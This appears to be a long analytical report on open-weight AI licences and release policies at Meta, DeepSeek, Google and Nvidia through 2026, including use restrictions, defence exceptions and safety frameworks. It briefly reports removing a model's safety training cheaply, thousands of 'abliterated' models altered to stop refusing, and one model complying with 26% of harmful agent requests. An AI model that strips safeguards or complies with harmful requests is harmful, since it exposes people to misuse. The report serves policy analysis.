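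The developers did control whom they helped. They refused to advise anyone who wanted to make sexual deepfakes and banned people who asked. This fitted their idea of freedom because it restricted their own unpaid help, not anyone's right to use the code. The refusals and bans worked only against people who revealed their plans. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that users were making pornography, but he tried not to look at those details because the reports helped him improve the software.

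Pressure from larger companies also affected the project. Google removed it from its search results, and GitHub put its page behind a login. One leader said the project wrote its public statements in response. He also removed pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login wall. The leaders resented that a rival project, whose page linked to a pornographic site, had apparently faced no such restrictions.

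The study covers a single project that had already taken a public stand on ethics, and the project's leaders helped recruit participants, so less scrupulous developers are missing. What people say in interviews may also differ from what they do. But one participant made a technical point that applies well beyond the project. He noted that apps that process photographs on their own servers can block nude images because the operator handles every picture, but developers can't do this when a program runs on the user's computer. Stability AI couldn't do it either once people had downloaded its weights, while Civitai still ran a server and had to pay for it.

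## Changes in the terms and openness of Meta's models

Stability AI changed its terms because it needed money and the goodwill of its users. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, depended less on either. Advertising paid for its Llama models, and in a public letter of July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could give them away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Over the next two years, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use, stopped publishing its new models and began selling access to AI models. It has since resumed publishing weights, though not those of its strongest model.

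### The Llama licences

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta tried and failed to remove the copies.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and let almost anyone download the weights and build products on them. The acceptable use policy banned uses including military and warfare applications, espionage, illegal weapons, child exploitation and unlicensed medical practice. The licence also protected Meta's market position by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies were that large, and several competed with Meta. Companies that passed 700 million later were unaffected.

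Later versions kept both the policy and the user threshold. The Llama 3.2 licence applied the acceptable use policy to everyone who uses the model, but exempted from its commercial terms anyone who receives the model as part of someone else's finished product. A phone company with a billion customers would therefore not need Meta's permission to buy help-desk software that runs on Llama, but the policy would still prohibit it from using that software for espionage.

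### The exception for defence work

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but the company had no way to stop it.

Three days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and the data company Scale AI. Bloomberg reported similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta extended access to NATO and to more allies in Europe and Asia.

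Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the reasons in a blog post. He argued that countries were competing over whose open models would become the world's standard, and that democracies would be better off if American models won rather than Chinese ones. He also wrote that Oracle was building a tool on Llama to help aircraft technicians find repairs in maintenance documents, and that Scale AI was adapting the model to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses.

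The maintenance tool is Meta's best example, since a blanket ban on military use would stop an air force from using Meta's models to search its repair manuals. Critics were more concerned about uses like Scale AI's. Later that month, The Intercept showed weapons experts an advertisement for Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version, in which the model advised on which bombs to use against a building. The experts called the advice worthless. A month before Meta's announcement, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had argued that commercial models were unfit for intelligence and targeting work. They considered the models too unreliable and warned that armed forces could exploit the personal data in the models' training material.

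Meta exempted particular users from its ban on military use but left the wording alone. It could have answered part of this criticism by narrowing the ban, for example to allow maintenance and office work but not targeting. The policies for later Llama models still forbid military use. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for people unsure whether the licence permits their plans, and it lists government agencies and their partners among them. Larkspur, the invented speech-recognition company, similarly sold a private licence without its surveillance ban, although Meta announced its exception publicly.

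The exception left the ban with little practical effect. It exempted American forces, whose lawyers would probably have insisted that they obey the ban. Chinese military researchers were still covered, but they had already ignored it. Llama was free, so Meta gained no licence fees from the change, but it gained an answer to politicians who accused it of helping China, and contractors gained a free model. Meta's ban on military use failed the fourth test, which is whether a developer keeps a commitment when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

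### The frameworks for deciding on a release

A licence restricts what people do with a model after its release. In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding whether to release a model. The rules covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta promised to "stop development" if a model would enable a catastrophe that nobody could otherwise cause and no safeguard could prevent it.

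Meta replaced these rules on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds a third area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability.

Under the new framework, staff first test a model without its safeguards and compare its abilities with a set of threat scenarios. In one scenario, a small group with little or moderate skill becomes able to do complex work on chemical or biological weapons. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then give the model one of three ratings.

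| Rating before safeguards | What it means | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario | Release it only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Even continued development could contribute substantially, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and nothing can mitigate that | Release it only on the same condition, and continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

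Meta's framework does not set a stricter threshold for open weights, but an open release is harder to justify. Meta cannot monitor or block people who run the model themselves, and those people can undo its safety training. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A model rated high could therefore meet Meta's standard if offered as an online service but not if released for download.

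In 2025, Meta promised to stop development, but the same sentence now commits it only to applying the measures in the table. Elsewhere, Meta still makes further development of a critical model conditional on tested safeguards, so the change matters less than it first appears. But the phrase "acceptable levels" leaves Meta a lot of discretion. At the critical level, Meta also promises to tighten access to the weights only as far as is "commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't make at the high level, where the danger is smaller.

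Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has final approval and also runs the lab that builds the models. He is responsible both for catching up with Meta's rivals and for stopping a launch that would help Meta do so.

The framework cannot replace an acceptable use policy, because it deals with different harms. It covers only outcomes that are catastrophic, that are either immediate or impossible to remedy, and that could not be achieved without general-purpose AI. Using a model to spy on tenants or harass a former partner would not affect the model's rating.

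### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta had also rebuilt its AI operation by the time it replaced its framework. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed users. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the companies covered by the defence exception, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Wang's team rebuilt Meta's methods over the following nine months.

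Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, the same day as the new framework. People could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could connect their software to it, but nobody outside Meta could download the weights. Kahn described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*, Meta already planned to release a version under an open-source licence.

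In a Bloomberg interview in June, Wang gave a safety reason for keeping the model closed. He said it had "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, especially biological ones, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. On this account, Meta could not contain those risks in an open release.

Meta had put much of this in writing before the interview. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that an unprotected version would help someone carry out one of the threat scenarios. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious behaviour over time. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower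 for use in the Meta AI assistant. The detection and monitoring depend on Meta running the model, so the report does not support the same judgement for downloadable weights.

Another set of results weakens the case for keeping the weights closed. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on "bottlenecks", the difficult steps towards a chemical or biological attack. Muse Spark scored higher than the best open model on chemical threats (66.7 against 53.3), lower on biological ones (50.0 against 56.3), and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0). If those scores are a fair guide, anyone with the skill to use Muse Spark's help could already get about as much from an open model. Withholding the weights would still have avoided adding another source of such help, and Meta's framework allowed for caution when tests could not rule out a danger.

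Meanwhile, Meta gained another reason to keep its best models closed. In July it released Muse Spark 1.1 and, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, sold developers access to its models for the first time. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness had relied on Meta not selling such access, so that releasing models openly would not reduce its revenue.

### Muse Glimmer and the board's criteria

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) noted that Meta had not released an open model for more than a year, so web pages that describe a "Llama 5" released in those months are wrong.

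Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which has no user threshold or list of forbidden uses. Every Llama licence since 2023 has included a written ban on military work, but neither that ban nor Llama's naming rules apply to Glimmer. Later Llama licences require anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. *Optime 30B*, a model that arpecious posted on Hugging Face, has Glimmer's documentation but mentions neither Meta nor Muse in its name.

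Meta trained Glimmer on data that Muse Spark models had generated, a method called distillation, so Glimmer also passed on some of the closed model's abilities. Distillation can make a model's abilities available even when its weights stay private. Glimmer is not necessarily as dangerous as Muse Spark, since a small model learns only part of what a large one can do, and Meta could leave hazardous subjects out of the data.

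On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions. He also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. Nolan suggested several business motives, including regaining momentum, reassuring investors and winning political support for an American alternative to Chinese open models.

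According to SiliconANGLE, Zuckerberg also wrote in the essay that Meta's board was adopting a new governance structure. It would let the board define safety criteria, which the company would use to decide whether to release each future model broadly. He wanted other leading developers to do the same.

Criteria set by the board would take part of the decision away from Wang, who both builds and approves the models. They would do less to restrain Zuckerberg, who controls about 61% of shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The promise would be stronger if Meta published the criteria before applying them, so that outsiders could see whether the board changed them to suit a particular model.

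### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta had already launched a newer version of Muse Spark before it released the weights of version 1.2. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta launched version 1.3 on 2 September without having decided whether to open it. Meta then launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it intends to keep closed. It released the weights of version 1.2 on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, 66 days after Zuckerberg's promise.

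Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, where no hosting company's filters apply.

Meta acknowledged that open weights raise considerations of their own, so it gave the model additional safety training. It reported strong safeguards in every category it measured and concluded that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It published detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Its April framework requires a prompt update to the safety report when a closed model becomes open. By October Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If it also changed the thresholds, meeting them in October does not mean the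 same as meeting them in April. Meta did not mention the board's criteria in the announcement.

The model also has a new licence, the Muse Model License. Meta describes it as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", which implies that some developers need a separate agreement. According to Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools, users must also pass an access gate to download the model from Hugging Face. Meta mentions no forbidden uses in its announcement, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Llama's ban on military work has returned. In arguing publicly that the model is safe, Meta relies on training and tests rather than on licence restrictions.

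| Model | Weights | Terms that protect Meta's business | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4, 2023–2025 | Open | Separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Acceptable use policy, including a ban on military use with exceptions for approved governments |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | Meta controls all access | Meta can refuse requests and block users |
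| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Open | None | None in the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Open | Free for many developers but not all | None mentioned in Meta's announcement |
| Muse Wonder, 2026 | Closed | Meta controls all access | Meta can refuse requests and block users |

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) links the release to the exemptions for open models in the EU's AI Act. The exemptions are unlikely to have been the main reason for the release, since they don't cover models with systemic risk or models whose licences require larger users to make a separate agreement. Kitson also reports that Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models.

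Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang gave security and performance as Meta's reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. A few weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had said in an interview that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to be "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them" (covered in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). He was objecting to models that the public cannot use in any form, so keeping Muse Wonder's weights closed does not quite contradict him. But it does weaken his argument that control over powerful AI should be widely shared, since Meta can withdraw or alter a model that only it runs.

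### Strategy or release discipline

Meta may have used test results to decide what to publish in 2026 and when. In April it found an elevated biological risk and kept the weights private, then added safety training to a later version and published that version. It had committed to roughly this procedure in February 2025, so it did not invent the rule to justify closing Muse Spark. It also documented the risk two months before Wang cited it to Bloomberg.

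Alternatively, Meta may have chosen which models to open on business grounds and cited safety as the reason. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Wang and other senior figures had discussed moving from open to closed development. Muse Spark's team was only starting its work then, so the model's test results can't have prompted that discussion. The discussion doesn't show that Meta had decided to close its models, and Meta said at the time that its position on open models had not changed. Still, its later actions are consistent with a business motive. Meta closed its models shortly before it began to sell access to them, and opened version 1.2 only after it had two stronger models to sell.

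Wang's explanations also became more general. In June he referred to specific risks in one model, but by October he was describing a policy of usually keeping the most advanced technology closed. That policy could make sense for safety, since more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but a company protecting its best product would naturally adopt it too.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can prefer to keep a model closed for commercial reasons and still be unwilling to publish one that fails its tests. Judging the commitment requires knowing whether the tests could have changed the outcome. Meta might have kept Muse Spark's weights closed in April even if the biological tests had found nothing, and it might have kept its promise to open version 1.2 even if the October tests had gone badly. It had announced that release two months in advance, which made a refusal more embarrassing.

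The full evaluation of Muse Spark Open would provide the best evidence, if it tests the model after attempts to remove its safety training. Meta rated the original Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, and version 1.2 is more advanced. For it to be rated moderate or lower as a download, Meta must have removed some dangerous knowledge, found safety training that is difficult to undo, or decided that other open models already offer the same help. If Meta removed the knowledge or made the training durable, it did what release discipline requires. If it relied on what other open models can do, it would need to explain why the same reasoning did not justify opening Muse Spark in April, when one of those models nearly matched Muse Spark in Meta's own tests.

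The evaluation would also need new results for cyberattacks and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using other software. In April Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower partly because the model was not very good at hacking, scoring 65.4% on a set of hacking challenges against 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also complied with 26.0% of harmful requests in AgentHarm, a test of agents, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta treated its agent results as a future baseline because the Meta AI assistant could not yet use people's other software as most of these attacks required. Muse Spark Open is built for coding and agent work, so neither reason for reassurance applies to it.

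Muse Wonder could also provide evidence. If Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower even if it were downloadable, but still keeps it closed, the reason must be something other than the framework. A high rating would be less conclusive, because Meta would then have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold the model.

Until such evidence appears, the business explanation accounts for more of the timing, although the risk Meta reported in April may well have been enough by itself to prevent an open release. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights should count as untested on the fourth test, because the company also had commercial reasons to keep them. Version 1.3 may provide a better test once Meta has replaced it with stronger models and has little more to earn from it, because publishing the weights would then cost the company almost nothing and please developers.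 If Meta still withheld them because of a failed safety test, and published the results, that would be good evidence that its framework can stop a release the company wants to make.

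## How DeepSeek, Google and Nvidia removed use restrictions from their licences

Meta followed other companies when it released Muse Glimmer without a list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek had dropped its list for a new model in January 2025. Nvidia left its restrictions out of a new licence in December 2025, and Google did the same for Gemma 4 in April 2026. None of the three described the change as giving up a safety measure, so it is easiest to see in the licences themselves.

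### DeepSeek's move to the MIT licence

The Chinese company DeepSeek began with terms much like BLOOM's. In a licence dated 23 October, DeepSeek (2023) said it wanted "both the open and responsible downstream use" of its models and had added restrictions so it could act against misuse. The licence banned eleven uses, including any military use, harming children, spreading false information to hurt people, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Like BLOOM's licence, it had a flow-down clause that also covered new models trained to imitate the original.

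Not every ban was clearly about safety. One covered "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements". Chinese law governed the licence, so the ban may have included political speech that the Chinese authorities censor.

DeepSeek would have had trouble enforcing the bans abroad. Its copyright permission was irrevocable, the licence had no general termination clause, and only courts in DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou could hear a dispute. If a company in Brazil had used a model for weapons work, DeepSeek would have had to sue it in China.

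Some users objected to the bans on principle. One posted *Please make it truly Open Source* on the Hugging Face page for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, asking the company to drop the restrictions or stop calling the model open source. The user apparently had DeepSeek's own AI write the post's legal analysis. The complaint was correct under the Open Source Initiative's definition, but there is no evidence that it influenced the company.

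DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. A thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1*, quotes the release note: "DeepSeek-R1 is now MIT licensed for clear open access." The older V2 and V3 models still had the 2023 licence. Clear access is a good reason to simplify a licence, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek dropped the ban on military use for R1.

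The 2023 licence's restrictions on automated decisions would have barred an insurer from letting a model cancel customers' policies without human review. R1's licence has no such restriction, so only the law limits an insurer that uses R1 this way.

### Google's move to Apache 2.0

Google's terms for its older Gemma models gave the company more power than DeepSeek had. Google could end a user's licence, require the deletion of every copy, and restrict any use that it "reasonably believes" broke the terms. The terms applied wherever a person had obtained Gemma. They also covered models trained on Gemma's output to perform like it, so a start-up that built a small model this way had to bind its customers to Google's list of forbidden uses.

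Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, without any of these conditions. It gave three reasons: researchers could build on the models "however they see fit" (autonomy), developers could run them privately on their own machines (control), and developers would be working with a licence they already knew (clarity).

The argument about control does little to justify the change, because people could already run older Gemma models on their own machines. The other two reasons are more relevant to the licence. By Google's count, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, and each variant was supposed to carry the old restrictions. In its announcement, Google did not mention the list of forbidden uses or what would replace it. The trade article *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4* presents the new licence as an answer to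 long-standing criticism from developers.

Google kept the old terms for its earlier models and last updated them the day before Gemma 4 came out. It also still restricts how people use Gemma 4 on Google's servers. According to a reply to Dawid_M's question on Google's developer forum, *GEMMA API. Important question*, anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google's online service must follow the company's Prohibited Use Policy, but people who download the weights do not have to.

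| Terms | Forbidden uses | Adapted versions | When a user loses rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek licence, 2023 | Eleven, including all military use | Must carry the same bans | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents |
| MIT licence, DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | None | May have other terms, with the original notices | No termination clause |
| Gemma terms, older models | Unlawful uses and those in a separate policy | Must carry the same bans | Google may terminate for any breach |
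| Apache 2.0, Gemma 4, 2026 | None | May have other terms, with the original notices | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents |

### Nvidia's guardrail clause

Nvidia, best known for its chips, also publishes models, including the Nemotron language models and the Cosmos simulation models. On 14 June, Nvidia (2024) issued an Open Model License that prohibited illegal uses, such as illegal surveillance and harassment. These bans added little to existing law, and the licence did not prohibit removing a model's safeguards.

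Nvidia had added such a rule by the following spring. Under the 28 April version of its licence, users' rights would end automatically if they were to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model (Nvidia, 2025). The clause applied even if no one was harmed. It also covered encryption, copy protection and login systems, so it protected Nvidia's property as well as the public. Nvidia also replaced the licence's short list of illegal uses with a link to its separate Trustworthy AI terms in that version.

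Under the clause, people with good reasons to change a safeguard could lose their licence. For example, a company might want a model to sort hate speech for a website's moderators, but find that it refuses to process the worst messages. If the company trained the model not to refuse, it would arguably have disabled a guardrail and lost its licence. Further training for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and the words "reduce the efficacy of" made no exception for this.

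On 24 October, Nvidia (2025) softened the rule to let users remove a guardrail if they put in place a "substantially similar" one that suited their use. The moderation company could train away the refusals, for example, if it added a filter that let only its moderators see the results. The October clause was a better safety rule than the April one because it required protection without requiring Nvidia's particular method. But users had to judge what counted as similar, and they lost their licence if they got it wrong.

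Less than two months later, Nvidia left the clause out of its newest terms. The Nemotron licence that Nvidia (2025) wrote in December has no rule about guardrails and no link to the Trustworthy AI terms. The general agreement that Nvidia (2026) released on 2 April has neither.

| Nvidia licence | Disabling a guardrail | Ethics terms | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Model License, June 2024 | Not mentioned | Bans illegal uses | Revocable on listed grounds |
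| Open Model License, April 2025 | Ends the user's rights | Trustworthy AI terms | Revocable on listed grounds |
| Open Model License, October 2025 | Ends the user's rights unless a similar guardrail replaces it | Trustworthy AI terms | Revocable on listed grounds |
| Nemotron licence, December 2025 | Not mentioned | None | Irrevocable, but ends if the user sues over patents or copyright |
| Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | Not mentioned | None | Irrevocable, but ends if the user sues over patents or copyright |

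Nvidia still has use restrictions in its separate Nvidia Community Model License. It forbids users to bypass guardrails, and also to use the models to improve other AI models without the company's written approval.

Nvidia did not apply the new Nemotron licence to every Nemotron model at once. It first released Nemotron 3 Super under the older Open Model License, then switched the model to the new one. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, posted on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, __JockY__ welcomed the removal of the "rug-pull clauses", presumably terms under which people could lose a model they had built on. The post listed guardrails, branding and limits on modification among the restrictions removed.

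__JockY__ had asked an AI model to compare the licences and fairly labelled the result "AI slop". The comparison quotes the guardrail clause but omits the exception for a similar replacement, which makes the old terms look harsher than they were. The complaint still had merit, because Nvidia's earlier licences let the company update the terms for legal and regulatory reasons and required users to accept the new version or stop using the model.

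### What OpenMDW-1.1 still forbids

On 28 May the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence meant to cover a model's weights, code, data and documentation together. It announced that Nvidia would use the licence for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron and Cosmos. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, called it "a simpler, more consistent standard". Nvidia has since used it for releases such as *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), which came out in August. By then Nvidia's newest licences had lacked the guardrail clause for months, so adopting OpenMDW confirmed a change Nvidia had already made.

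The licence is less than a page of plain text. It lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" as long as they pass on the licence and the original notices. It puts no limits on what people do with a model's output, and it drops Nvidia's earlier requirement that users cover the company's legal costs if someone sues over their use of a model.

Michael Dolan, a lawyer at the Linux Foundation, submitted the OpenMDW-1.1 licence to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) affirmed that the licence does not discriminate against any field of use, as the Initiative's definition of open source requires.

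Users still lose the licence if they sue over patents or copyright in the model materials, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 covered only patent suits, and comments from corporate lawyers led to the addition of copyright suits.

Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, objected to this in the discussion that followed. Suppose a volunteer publishes code under the MIT licence, and a company copies it into a model release without the required notice. If the volunteer sues, they lose the right to use the company's model, even if the company broke the MIT licence on purpose. Chestek called this "antithetical to open source principles".

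Dolan replied that the volunteer could still sue and win damages, or even a court order stopping the model's distribution. He doubted that someone who thinks a model is unlawful would want to keep using it, and noted that there are many alternatives. He is right that the clause gives the company no immunity, but a small firm whose product already runs on the model would have to replace it before suing. Richard Fontana of Red Hat added that the licence does not make clear which materials belong together, so a claim about one model might end a person's rights to others.

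Nvidia's licences once ended a user's rights if they disabled a safeguard. Under OpenMDW, a user can remove every safeguard and keep the licence, but loses it if they sue Nvidia for copying. The companies therefore dropped only the conditions that protected other people.

### How dependence puts pressure on a licence

By 2026 many businesses ran important services on open-weight models. Airbnb told Bloomberg in 2025 that it used Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service because they were "fast and cheap", according to a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported that, a year later, Airbnb's assistant was handling about 80,000 conversations a day on customised versions of Qwen.

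A company that builds its assistant on another developer's model has good reason to avoid a licence that the developer can terminate. If the assistant ran on an older Gemma model and one team broke Google's policy, Google could terminate the licence and require the company to delete the model, including its customised versions. The more the company depends on the model, the more this could harm its business. But the threat of termination is also the main reason for companies to follow a use restriction.

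The figures for Airbnb come from a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They investigated Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. It also concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands".

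The chairs compared these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warned that an AI model would be harder to find than a radio mast, since people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Their twelve recommendations included an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

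The chairs were making a political case, and three companies cannot represent all of American business. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect. Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States, so Alibaba could not switch them off the way a supplier might stop servicing its equipment. But the report is good evidence of how little influence a developer has over companies like these. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Without a customer relationship, a developer has little way of knowing how a company uses its model.

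The chairs worried that developers would later exploit users' dependence on their models, and pointed to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot's K3 licence, for example, has a $20 million revenue threshold. A company that has already built a model into its products could then have to pay for it, at least when it wants the next version.

The report came out after all three licence changes, so it can't have caused them. Its call for an American alternative may still affect future licences, because developers will find it harder to replace Qwen with a model that has stricter terms.

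### The July 2026 letter

Businesses' dependence on open-weight models also gave them a reason to defend the models politically. In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 performed nearly as well as leading American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese developers accused of copying American ones.

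On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, Axios reported, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included the Linux Foundation and DoorDash, which the House chairs were investigating.

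The signatories argued that open weights lower prices, increase competition and stop customers from getting locked into one provider. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but wanted safety to come from outside researchers who test models, defenders with access to the same abilities as attackers, and protections tied to demonstrated harms. They did not mention use restrictions in licences.

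The signatories also defended ordinary distillation, which the letter distinguishes from unlawful copying of closed models. Willison thought this defence was the only surprising part of the letter. It was a change for Google, whose older Gemma terms applied the list of forbidden uses to distilled models.

Many signatories had money at stake, including Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run open models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned whether the support was genuine. Michele Catasta, a signatory and president of the coding company Replit, told the magazine that a ban would set an awful precedent.

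Anthropic was the best-known company that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. He also opposed a ban on Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", but he rejected the claim that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Anthropic therefore wanted to settle the question with the safety tests it had proposed.

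Critics suspected closed developers of self-interest too. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting large companies from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published before OpenAI signed the letter, pointed out that closed developers stood to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thought limits on access could favour large AI companies. Its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* recommended rules based on a model's abilities and on enforceable controls.

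Hardly anyone in this dispute openly supported a complete ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked who was leading the other side and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it." The main participants also did not propose bringing back licence restrictions as a compromise between a ban and unrestricted release, and by July 2026 they were arguing about laws and tests.

### Stated reasons and competition

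DeepSeek, Google and Nvidia all said they wanted simpler or clearer terms. None said it had lost users to a rival with a looser licence, so explaining the changes that way is an inference, although a reasonable one.

Competitors' licences support the explanation that competition led Google to drop its use restrictions. In mid-2026, AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* listed recent models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral under Apache 2.0 and Z.AI's GLM-5 under MIT. It named Llama as the only holdout with a custom licence, although other developers, such as MiniMax, also had one. Google would have been unusual among these rivals if it had kept its restrictions for Gemma 4. Competition explains DeepSeek's decision less well, because DeepSeek moved earlier, when fewer rivals had permissive terms.

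The American developer Arcee AI was more direct about competition when it moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW. It argued in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that a shared licence lets customers choose the best model instead of asking "which license you are willing to accept". Trinity had no use restrictions to remove, but the same reasoning would apply to a company whose licence had them.

Nvidia has a further incentive to drop restrictions, because a guardrail clause that made lawyers hesitate over Nemotron could cost it far more in chip sales than it gained by enforcing the clause. Nvidia hasn't given this as its reason.

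The wish for simplicity can't fully explain why developers across the industry removed use restrictions. Moonshot and MiniMax added complicated revenue thresholds in the same market, and customers' lawyers have to read those too. Developers seem willing to accept the friction of a custom licence when it brings in money. A ban on harmful uses causes similar friction but earns nothing, so it is easier to drop.

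All three companies fail the first of the four tests for the models they moved to permissive terms, because the current licences do not contain the commitment. They probably also fail the fourth, which is whether a developer keeps a promise when doing so is costly. That judgement is less certain, because the cost of keeping the bans is inferred from the market and from developers' complaints.

### How much protection was lost

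Defenders of permissive licences can argue that the public lost very little when the use restrictions were removed. Developers rarely enforced them, many downstream applications never mentioned them, and copyright may not protect a model's weights. On this view, the real protection comes from the safeguards in the model, the companies that host it, and the law.

People seem to have ignored the guardrail clause. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has altered to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Most of these models never had a clause like Nvidia's, so the count doesn't measure how many people broke that clause, but it does show that removing safeguards became common and that people do it in public.

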